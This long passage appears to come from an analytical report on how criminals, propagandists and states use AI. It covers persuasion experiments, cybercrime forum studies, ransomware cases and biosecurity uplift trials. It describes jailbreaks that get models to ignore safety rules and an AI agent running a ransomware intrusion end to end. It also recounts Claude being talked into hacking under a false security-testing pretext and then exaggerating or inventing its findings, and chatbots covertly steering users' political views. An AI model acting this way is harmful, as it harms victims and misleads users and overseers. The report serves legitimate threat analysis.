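|---|---|---|---|
| GlavMed | Anyone | 1,037 | $292 |
| RX-Promotion | Anyone | 415 | $428 |
| SpamIt | Invited spammers | 305 | $3,320 |

The top tenth of affiliates brought in 75–90% of each programme's revenue. The five most successful each earned more than $1 million in one year, while a typical GlavMed affiliate earned less than a dollar a day.

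Sending the most email did not make an affiliate rich. The operator of the Storm botnet earned $169,000 from advertising SpamIt's shops directly. The highest earner made $4.6 million from web advertising, and another affiliate made nearly $3 million from spam sent through several botnets. Researchers studying Storm had estimated that its pharmacy emails could bring in $3.5 million a year, which would have meant at least $1 million in commission. Either the estimate was too high or much of Storm's spam earned money elsewhere, since botnet owners also rented out their networks and worked for rival programmes. McCoy and colleagues could not explain why some affiliates earned so much more than others.

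GlavMed and SpamIt also had more potential customers than they had reached. Each gained about 3,400 to 3,600 new customers a week on average, with no sign that the supply was running out. Together they paid about $62 million in commissions but only about $11.5 million for the drugs. Commissions also compensated affiliates for taking legal risks, so not all of the difference reflects the difficulty of finding buyers, but the programmes plainly valued people who could bring in customers.

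AI could therefore increase sales if it helped affiliates reach more buyers, at least until the few payment companies that served the pharmacies limited further growth. The increase would depend on which affiliates it helped. Doubling the sales of the weaker 90% of GlavMed's affiliates would raise the programme's revenue by 10–15%, while doubling those of the top tenth would raise it by 85–90%.

### False stories and scarce attention

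In an influence operation, a government or other group tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind the messages. The operator has nothing to sell and no payment to collect, so it mainly needs people to see and believe the messages.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that AI will add little to these operations because false stories were already cheap and plentiful. The average internet user reads very little misinformation. A small group of very active users reads most of it, often because they are strongly partisan or distrust institutions. More supply would increase reading only if some demand were unmet, and Simon and his colleagues see no sign of that. They also point out that conspiracy theories are available online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries.

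Better fakes also have limited reach, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. Reliable news is so much more common that AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to give misinformation the advantage. AI can also tailor a story to a reader, but the operator still has to pay to reach that reader, a cost that Simon, Altay and Mercier identify as the bottleneck.

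Their argument concerns average readers in wealthy democracies, and they accept that AI could do more damage elsewhere. It applies less well to rare successes. If a fake post has a one in 100,000 chance of spreading widely, an operator who writes 1,000 posts has about a 1% chance of at least one success. With 100,000 posts, the chance is about 63%. Making posts easier to write could therefore matter even if nearly every post fails, provided that platforms do not remove the accounts first.

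### How far AI-made campaigns have spread

Published reports on real campaigns mostly support the argument about attention. OpenAI rates covert campaigns that use ChatGPT on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started. In its first report on these campaigns, in 2024, OpenAI rated none above the second level, according to The Decoder.

Two years later, OpenAI put an operation linked to China at the lowest level. The operation had spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Most of its posts got little or no response, and no genuine account with a large following repeated the claims.

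Some posts did attract attention, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) attributes this mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. Using AI to write the content did not seem decisive. In a romance scam that the same report calls "Date Bait", targeted adverts on social media appear to have brought in many of the victims. The schoolboy with the fake voucher shop also reached his audience by buying adverts, in his case from Google.

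Other operators try to use someone else's audience or reputation. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre that Russian operators used to try to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The local people they hired wrote much of what the centre published without AI, and apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT for other jobs, such as forging supposedly leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented journalists to get their articles into news outlets.

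Influence operations still take labour when operators use AI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI described a Chinese campaign against dissent as large-scale and "resource-intensive". OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) shows operators trying to save labour on posting by asking ChatGPT for code that would log in to several social networks and manage their accounts there. Automated posting helps with distribution more directly than better writing does, but the accounts still need followers.

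These reports have three weaknesses. OpenAI can study only the campaigns it catches, and it may miss very successful ones. It also has an interest in showing that misuse of its products does little damage. Finally, likes and replies do not measure belief. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

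### When someone agrees to listen

Once a conversation starts, AI is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model or a human for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

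The models moved opinion by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8, even though they had chosen and prepared the topics. Eight hours of training with the AI did not significantly improve the debaters' results. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7.

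The models' main advantage was speed. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, their advantage over the trained debaters disappeared. Conversations that contained more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones, so a dishonest operator loses little persuasive power by making facts up.

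Five to ten months later, however, the 13-point effect had shrunk to about 2 points, still more than the humans' effect, which was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Hackenburg and colleagues note that these were paid volunteers and that persuasive skill does not give anyone unlimited reach. To find out what happens in ordinary use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided the participants into three groups:

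- One group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another group had an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks.
- The last group also had an unmodified chatbot, but at the end each person had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point (margin of error −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

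Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in that group never saw it mentioned. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it come up, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more opportunities.

Low exposure explains only a factor of about two in the gap between the covert argument and an open conversation. Among people the argument reached, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. The covert argument was shorter, with a median of 54 words naming basic income compared with 212 in the open conversation. Its effect also had time to fade, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.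 The effect was larger, about 0.14, among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, though they may differ from the others in ways that affect the result.

Participants who used the covert chatbot were more likely to call it biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator who tried harder to persuade users would risk losing more of them.

### Who controls the channel

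More than a billion people use chatbots, so the companies that run them already have the audience that spammers and propagandists lack. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. The scarcity of attention is less reassuring in the case of these companies, because people come to them.

The two results from Velez and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Suppose a company quietly adjusts a chatbot with a million users, and an outsider messages a million strangers. A 1-point effect would gain the company about 10,000 supporters. If one stranger in a thousand agrees to a full conversation, a 21-point effect would gain the outsider 210. About one stranger in 21 would have to agree for him to match the company. The response rate is invented, and the company's true gain could be zero, but the example shows how an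 outsider can persuade a larger share of the people he reaches and still gain fewer supporters, because he reaches far fewer people.

A 1-point shift among a chatbot's users can decide a close vote. If 40% of voters used the same chatbot, the shift would raise support in a referendum from 49.8% to 50.2%. However, the researchers chose basic income partly because few people hold firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on issues that already divide voters. Covert persuasion also leaves evidence in the chatbot's answers. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and this quickly made the news.

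Outsiders can still reach some people through chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links to Russia. An attacker who gets a false story into the material that chatbots search can therefore reach their users and gain some of the chatbots' credibility. But the attacker cannot choose who asks about the story, and few people may ask. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

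An outsider can also build an audience through relationships. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that befriend people and later feed them misinformation as entirely speculative. Since then, the romance-baiting experiment has shown that a program can win a volunteer's trust within a week. It is still unclear how many strangers would reply to the opening message.

A field trial could measure whether reaching people is the bottleneck in AI persuasion. Researchers could randomly divide 150,000 people into three groups. An AI would text political arguments to the first group, volunteers would text the second, and the third would receive nothing. A month later, the researchers would survey a sample of each group, including people who never replied. If the AI is more persuasive than the volunteers in conversation but the groups' average opinions barely differ, reaching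 people is the bottleneck. If the AI also gets far more people to reply, better capability is easing that bottleneck. A similar trial with a harmless request instead of a political argument would test the same thing for scams.

Social media companies could publish how many real people saw the posts of each campaign they remove, which is evidence OpenAI does not have. They could also check whether campaigns that use AI reach more people per account. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits of chatbots, in which outsiders regularly ask each one the same questions and look for sudden political changes in the answers. The auditors could also ask about false stories already circulating, such as the one about Talarico, and record how often each chatbot repeats them.

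## What criminals have done with AI so far

The larger of two recent forum studies, by Hughes and colleagues, concluded that by the end of 2025 people on open cybercrime forums talked a lot about AI but had gained little from it. They searched an archive of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

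Software sorted the threads into topics, and no AI topic passed 100 new threads in a month. Those counts are too low, because the software failed to assign a topic to 44% of the threads on six boards devoted to AI. The researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They picked 300 at random and 300 by topic, and a language model flagged the rest as being about vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads were important because the flagged threads alone made vibe coding look far more common than it was.

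Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the Stand-Alone Complex, one person can buy a "crime gang in a box", a set of AI agents that does the work now split among a chain of specialists. In Vibercrime, chatbots help with code and routine tasks and make it easier for beginners to start, but the way criminals organise their work doesn't change. They found traces of both futures, but neither had fully arrived.

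### Beginners gained the least

Criminals have sold chatbots such as WormGPT as models without safety limits. Forum members asked for free access to them and speculated about what they might do, but Hughes and colleagues saw no significant sign that they helped beginners learn to hack or build working tools. The apparent developers of one such product withdrew it and admitted it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, which anyone could copy with a well-known trick.

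Members who could already program did better. One had tried ten scripts for fetching emails before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. Others warned that users have to know enough to notice when the code is wrong. Beginners also had an easier option in the ready-made scripts that already circulate on the forums. When one member explained how to use DeepSeek R1 to disguise malware, another replied that such methods would make a security analyst's job easy. The researchers found no credible account of a model discovering a new software flaw or meaningfully improving an attack.

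Part of the reason these people have gained so little from AI may be that AI companies kept the capability from them. The lack of uplift is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that capability is not what holds them back. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, were hard to find and stopped working within days. Some switched to slower, less capable open models on their own computers. Hughes and colleagues think the safeguards had a real effect by adding cost and trouble. If so, the safeguards prevented some uplift, which could appear if good models without them became easy to run.

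Beginners also wanted contact with other hackers. Many valued learning from them as much as the skills themselves, and disliked finding chatbot text in replies.

### More pages and less money per page

AI made the biggest difference in businesses that were already automated and earned little per item. One is search spam, in which people fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024, spammers complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and Google was putting AI summaries above its results. They responded by producing more pages with language models, though the pages still needed a lot of editing to avoid penalties. Others sold AI-written e-books. Schemes like these often made only a few hundred dollars a week.

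People who ran romance scams or sold sexual chats under false identities used AI to make pictures, clone voices and pass identity checks. Some found they were also losing customers to companion chatbots. Others thought contact with a real person had become more valuable and advised charging more for it. AI made these services cheaper to supply but left sellers short of paying customers.

The researchers found almost no discussion of agents that could set up servers, run botnets or cash out, although they regard this dull work as the main obstacle to growth. They also suggest that AI's largest effect on cybercrime may come through the job market. If AI puts programmers out of work, some may turn to fraud. That would weaken one of the restraints Murphy and Stone described, which is that skilled people can earn a good living legally.

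### The view from closed forums

In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) also covered forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting. They used a search tool from Flare, the security company where Paquette works, and kept 163 of 12,707 results after excluding irrelevant threads, pornography, cryptocurrency trading schemes and bare lists of tools.

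| | Hughes and colleagues | Dupont and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | November 2022 to December 2025 | January to July 2025 |
| Read closely | 3,203 threads | 163 conversations |
| Forums | Open to anyone | 21, from beginners' forums to vetted ones |
| Where AI looked most useful | Bulk content, social media bots, some romance scams | Fraud and social engineering |
| Agents that run parts of the business | Almost no discussion | Ideas and adverts |
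| Overall picture | Piecemeal adoption | "Experimental curiosity" |

Members of the closed forums seem to have been more ambitious. Dupont and colleagues rated nearly a third of the conversations as highly technical. Members discussed chatbots that would let a caller rehearse a deception, assistants for scam call centres and agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims. In March 2025, members of the Exploit forum asked for a section on AI, and the forum added one. But a plan or an advert doesn't prove that a working tool exists. Forum members named 27 AI products made for crime, and only six came up more than twice.

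Distrust slowed adoption too. Members warned each other that OpenAI and Anthropic watch their users and cooperate with police, and that sellers of criminal chatbots might have built in a way to steal what their customers stole.

The two studies agree on the main point, which makes it more believable, but both rely on what people chose to write. States and closed gangs rarely discuss their work on forums, and some of the people who do post are police or security analysts posing as criminals. Hughes and colleagues reply that a method that worked would normally lead to guides, tools and services for sale. That argument is reasonable for a method thousands could use, but weaker for a gang that uses a model to read its victims' files, because the gang has nothing to sell. One forum member made the same point about making money online, writing that the few who succeed would never want attention.

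Both sets of data also end before the strongest models of 2026 appeared. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes what came next, though less systematically. Since January 2026, people who normally recruit coders and social engineers have also been advertising for specialists in prompting AI models. Others resell access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, or advertise voice bots for phone fraud. Sophos did not verify the sellers' claims, and one administrator's post about a tool for hiding malware was nearly identical to a post on X from the day before. The recruitment adverts are a little more convincing, since people offering to pay for a skill presumably find it scarce. Forum veterans were divided over Anthropic's Mythos model.

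### Cases sorted by stage

Individual cases show what criminals have tried beyond the forums, though security companies publish the striking ones. Several come from Uren's *Ransomware Uses AI To Amp Up Negotiations*. In *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, recounts two cases from Anthropic's 2025 reports on misuse of its models.

| Case | What AI helped with | What came of it |
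|---|---|---|
| Black Basta, in chats leaked in 2025 | Letters in English, coding | AI's share of the group's income unknown |
| Seller of ransomware kits, 2025 | Building malware | Kits on sale for $400 to $1,200 |
| Criminal using Claude Code, 2025 | Nearly every step of extorting at least 17 organisations | Demands sometimes above $500,000, payments unknown |
| Hacker of nine Mexican government agencies | Break-ins | Struggled to make money |
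| Hacker in Ethiopia, at least 14 companies | Break-ins | Struggled to make money |
| JADEPUFFER, 2026 | Nearly the whole intrusion | Paying could not restore the data |
| INC and Lynx ransomware groups, 2026 | Collecting logins | Logins used for data extortion |
| FulcrumSec, since 2025 | Reading stolen files, pressing victims | Some payments |
| Leak Bazaar, 2026 | Sorting stolen data for sale | Nine listings, none added since May |
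| Sellers of fake identities | Opening and unfreezing accounts | Income unknown |

Most cases in which AI did the hacking brought in no known money. In Mexico and Ethiopia, the hackers broke into many organisations but could not turn the access into cash.

JADEPUFFER shows the gap most clearly. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, describes the attack for the cloud security company Sysdig, which calls it the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from end to end:

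1. The agent entered through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched the server for passwords.
2. It moved on to its real target, a separate database server, and tried to create an administrator account there. When the login failed, it had a working fix 31 seconds later.
3. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.
4. It displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so not even the attacker could have restored the records.

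The payment address in the note appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. It also belongs to a live wallet that has received about 46 Bitcoin, so Clark cannot say whether the model copied it from its training data or the operator owns it. He also does not know how the agent got the database password, which a person may have supplied.

This failure is limited evidence, because saving a key takes one line of code, which a more careful operator or a better model would include. The lasting difficulty is persuading a victim to trust and pay an unknown extortionist, and JADEPUFFER never got far enough to test that.

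The INC and Lynx extortion groups already knew how to collect money. Uren links them to FortiBleed, a June 2026 campaign in which AI helped harvest logins they used for extortion. He thinks they are trying to make up for less frequent payments by hacking more often, which would work only if access still limits their income.

### Using AI after the theft

The hacking group FulcrumSec breaks in by simple means, such as exposed passwords and unpatched software, and uses AI to understand what it has stolen. In June 2026 it claimed to have taken 1.3 terabytes from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy, including details of five unannounced drug programmes. It said that a team of AI agents had studied the company's private research models and that the data could save a competitor three to five years. It asked for $25 million. After an earlier theft from the technology company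 Avnet, the group claimed that it had used ChatGPT to summarise the stolen data and paid for this with Avnet's OpenAI key.

These claims come from an extortionist, who gains by exaggerating. But Uren says that FulcrumSec has sometimes received money, which separates it from the hackers in Mexico and Ethiopia. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) describes AI as a productivity tool that makes existing work cheaper, which fits FulcrumSec. SANS, a security training organisation, reports that AI can now sort stolen data in hours, a job that once took a gang's dedicated staff weeks.

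Other gangs use AI to frighten victims about legal consequences. Lawyers at the firm Kennedys told an insurance magazine in July 2026 that well-organised groups had begun sending victims AI-written analyses of the fines and lawsuits they might face, according to Paubox's *Ransomware groups now send victims AI written legal risk reports*. The documents arrive while investigators are still working out what the attackers took. The timing may matter more than the quality of the analysis, because a victim who cannot yet check a claim may pay to be safe.

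Leak Bazaar tried to sell this kind of sorting to other criminals. Its founder, "Snow", advertised the service in March (Harper, 2026, *Leak Bazaar*). Snow promised to strip out useless system files, organise the rest with machine learning, and have human analysts check the result. Suppliers would keep 70% of the proceeds. A buyer could pay full price for the only copy or half price for data that others could also buy, so a supplier would earn more from three half-price sales than from one exclusive sale. Snow wanted at least 100 gigabytes of data from companies with more than $10 million in revenue.

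Harper concludes that refining stolen data is often the real bottleneck, but the market for that service looks small. ransomware.live's *Leakbazaar* shows nine victims, all listed on 10 May, and no new ones by November. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* gives asking prices from $7,000 to $100,000. Even if all nine had sold once at the highest price, the total would have been $900,000, about a thousandth of a year's ransom payments. Private sales may have gone unrecorded, and gangs with their own language model may have seen no reason to give up 30%.

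At the cash-out stage, criminals have used AI mainly to get past identity checks. One vendor offered a one-year package of deepfake tools for about $3,000, and other services use AI to forge documents or to get frozen accounts released. TRM Labs has not seen ransomware gangs use AI to move coins between addresses, probably because software already automates that step. The company says the bottleneck is converting coins into ordinary money, which takes verified accounts and money mules.

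### Whether losses are rising

TRM Labs scores the use of AI in cryptocurrency crime at 54 out of 100, up from 28 in 2024. The score is a vendor's index and rests partly on the judgement of the company's own experts. It combines how common AI is, how many stages of a crime it touches and how advanced the use is, so one well-documented experiment can raise the score without any increase in harm. The company also found that the share of scam reports in which AI played a part has grown about thirteenfold since 2022. That figure doesn't show how large the share is now, because a rise from 0.1% to 1.3% and a rise from 5% to 65% are both thirteenfold.

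Recorded losses are better evidence, and they differ by type of crime. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to romance-baiting and similar investment scams in 2025, up 24% from $5.8 billion in 2024. Both forum studies predicted that AI would help most with this kind of crime. But victims' willingness to report changes from year to year, and the figures do not separate scams that used AI from those that did not. Dupont and colleagues cite early evidence from Chainalysis that scams using AI are bigger and more profitable, but this may be because the best-organised gangs adopted AI first.

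Cryptocurrency thefts show that the number of attacks can be a poor measure of harm. TRM Labs recorded 201 hacks in the first half of 2026, compared with 83 a year earlier, and thinks AI has helped less skilled attackers reuse known exploits. Yet 4% of the hacks, or about eight, accounted for three quarters of the roughly $980 million in losses. The other 193 averaged about $1.3 million each. If half of those would not have happened without AI, then AI added about $120 million in losses, or an eighth of the total.

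Ransomware gangs also named 2,279 victims in the second quarter of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, and GuidePoint Security counted a record 91 active groups. This could mean AI is helping beginners enter ransomware, but people also often move to a new group when an old one collapses, and only about one in three new groups ever becomes established. The five busiest groups still named more than 40% of the victims. Total ransom payments fell slightly in 2025.

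### Why a flat total fits both views

People who think capability matters little can cite that flat total as evidence that more attacks brought in no more money. Others can reply that payments would have collapsed without AI. Suppose gangs attack 4,000 organisations one year and 6,000 the next, and each victim who pays gives them $400,000. If 1,000 victims pay in the first year and 960 in the second, total payments fall from $400 million to $384 million. The table shows three explanations for the second year's figures.

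| What AI did | Attacks without AI | Victims who would have paid without AI | Ransoms without AI | Ransoms AI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because few gangs used it | 6,000 | 960 | $384 million | $0 |
| Made 2,000 more attacks possible, whose victims paid as often as the others | 4,000 | 640 | $256 million | $128 million |
| Made 2,000 more attacks possible, but gangs could collect from only 960 victims | 4,000 | 960 | $384 million | $0 |

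In the second row, victims were refusing more often and AI made up for most of the loss, as we would expect on the capability view. In the third, something after the break-in was the limiting factor. Researchers would observe the same totals in all three rows. For 2025, the forum studies partly support the first row, since few of the people they covered had found a profitable use for AI. That makes the year's flat total a poor test of either view, and 2026 will be a better one.

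The rows differ more in damage than in ransom. SaferAI's model uses $650,000 as the cost of a small company's recovery, so 2,000 additional attacks would do $1.3 billion of damage. In the third row, AI would be responsible for all of that damage without making the gangs any richer.

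## Attackers who do not need a profit

A ransomware gang that cannot collect money will eventually stop attacking, but spies and saboteurs do not need to collect any. Better technical tools should therefore help spies and saboteurs more than extortionists.

These attackers face other limits. Spies have to make sense of what they steal, and governments that order sabotage risk retaliation. People who want to kill on a large scale need materials, helpers and practical skill.

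### Sabotage disguised as ransomware

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware began disabling computers across Ukraine. Russian military intelligence had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The malware spread using stolen passwords and the same leaked exploit that WannaCry had used, and it reached foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

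NotPetya's ransom screen demanded $300 in Bitcoin, but paying could not have restored the files, because the code each victim had to send the attackers was random text that nobody could have used to find a key. The attackers' email provider also closed their only contact address the same day. Victims paid about $10,000 in all, while the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

A shortage of money mules or willing payers could not have prevented NotPetya. Its creators needed a way into one widely used supplier, an exploit that was already public, and staff on a government salary. AI could do or speed up much of the technical work.

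The main restraint on states is political. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, so a government that releases such a weapon may harm itself. Better hacking tools do not remove these risks. But if AI makes attackers harder to identify, as Murphy and Stone expect, governments may fear retaliation less.

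### A state that still has to launder

North Korea has a state's resources but steals because it needs money. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with the software Bybit's managers used to approve transfers, so the managers authorised a payment without seeing its true details. The FBI blamed North Korea five days later. The theft brought in nearly twice as much as all ransomware gangs collected that year.

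The thieves did not have to persuade Bybit to pay, but they still had to turn the coins into money the North Korean government could spend, with the help of laundering networks such as Huione. The government can wait, and its hackers do not fear arrest at home. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said investigators had lost track of about 28% of the money and frozen less than 4%. The need to launder money seems to delay North Korea more than deter it.

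Chainalysis attributed about $2 billion of thefts in 2025 to North Korea, a record total from fewer known attacks than the year before. The country's income from theft therefore depends mainly on stealing from the few companies that hold very large sums. AI that helped its hackers break into one more exchange like Bybit would add far more to that income than AI that helped them rob a hundred small ones.

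### Spies who delegate to AI

Much of the cost of espionage is skilled labour, and AI agents can now do a lot of it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. A typical operation ran as follows:

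1. A person chose the target and told Claude that he worked for a security firm testing its defences.
2. Claude scanned the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. In Anthropic's example, this took one to four hours.
3. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approved the break-in.
4. Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, and sorted the data it found by its value to an intelligence service.
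5. A person decided which data to take.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the group's tactical work. If people had previously done all of it, the same staff could now run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. The group mostly used publicly available hacking tools, which suggests that AI gave it more labour rather than new techniques.

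Some outside experts were unconvinced. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a commentary listed by the University of Melbourne, criticises Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the attacking computers' addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them. The commentary also calls the campaign's success limited.

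The 80–90% figure leaves out any work the group did without Claude, because Anthropic could see only what the group did with it. Anthropic also did not report how many organisations the group could break into without AI, a number needed to measure the uplift.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise for several newer cases, three of which involve attackers who were not after money.

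| Attackers | Targets | What AI did | What they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Ran phishing, sorted stolen data, rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts; over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searched network equipment and security products for unknown flaws | More than a dozen possible flaws in one month; personal data on students and citizens |
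| One French-speaking activist | European parties, media and think tanks | Helped write an exploit, scouted targets, reviewed code | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

The activist's campaign is the best evidence that AI lowers the barrier to entry. He kept it up alone for a month and paid nothing for the AI, because he used access keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. The difference now is how well they organise AI agents into a working operation.

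Anthropic says it picked the most notable cases, so the cases do not show how common such campaigns are. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, Fable and Mythos.

Stolen files are useless to spies until someone reads them, a problem similar to cashing out. The Russian group took hundreds of gigabytes of data and used AI to extract and organise it. AI can therefore relieve a shortage of analysts as well as hackers, although it cannot make a government act on the intelligence.

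### One event can outweigh thousands

A limit on the number of attacks does not limit the damage from the worst one. NotPetya, a single attack, did about 100 times the yearly damage from ransomware against small companies in SaferAI's model. Developers who set capability thresholds for catastrophic harm therefore do not have to show that AI will produce a large number of attacks.

If a sabotage unit has enough staff for ten operations a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of a disaster within the year is about 1%. Better tools that raise the chance per operation to one in 100 would raise the yearly risk to nearly 10%, even with the same staff and the same number of operations.

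The yearly risk still depends on the number of attempts, and would be about 5% with five operations instead of ten. Non-technical needs also matter in a one-off attack, because they lower its chance of success. If an attacker has a 20% chance of making a sound plan, a 10% chance of getting the materials and a 5% chance of doing the practical work correctly, the whole attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of success. AI that made the plan certain to be sound would raise that to one in 200. But while the practical work has only a 5% chance of success, the total cannot exceed 5%, however much AI helps with the other steps.

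Unlike a ransomware gang, an attacker who gets only one try also cannot learn from failure. So the argument that a single attack could cause a catastrophe defeats the claim that a shortage of staff or payment makes catastrophe unlikely, but some non-technical obstacles remain.

### What people who want mass harm lack

Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, and those who do have often lacked the ability. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money, laboratories and trained scientists, tried and failed to make an effective biological weapon in the early 1990s. It then turned to nerve gas and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who already worked with the bacteria. He died before he could be tried.

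Those cases suggest that the effect of AI depends heavily on who uses it. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish four kinds of user.

| User | What AI mainly adds | What matters most besides AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lone actor | Information and help when something goes wrong | Lack of expertise and practical skill |
| Organised group | Information that members can act on together | How well they pool skills and equipment |
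| Insider | Help for someone who already has access | Checks inside the institution, which the insider may be able to bypass |
| State | A small relative gain on a large base | Specialists, equipment and private data it already has |

Willing attackers could also get help from people with more technical ability. *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* (Neves, 2026) finds that violent extremists use AI mainly for translation, propaganda and, more recently, planning attacks. They remain well behind cybercriminals, but the two groups increasingly share members, and some criminals now market AI tools to extremists. The tools Neves describes are mostly for harassment and extortion, so they are weak evidence about mass killing.

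Physical weapons present obstacles that software does not. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for missiles and rockets. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members were asking Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. An AI agent can rewrite code many times in an hour, but the cell had to build and fire a rocket to find out whether the code worked.

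### Beginners in a laboratory

Biology raises the same difficulty, because making a virus takes practical skill as well as instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much AI helps a beginner (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). In summer 2025 they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet without AI, and the rest to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

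For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They had goals but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks modelled how scientists build a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

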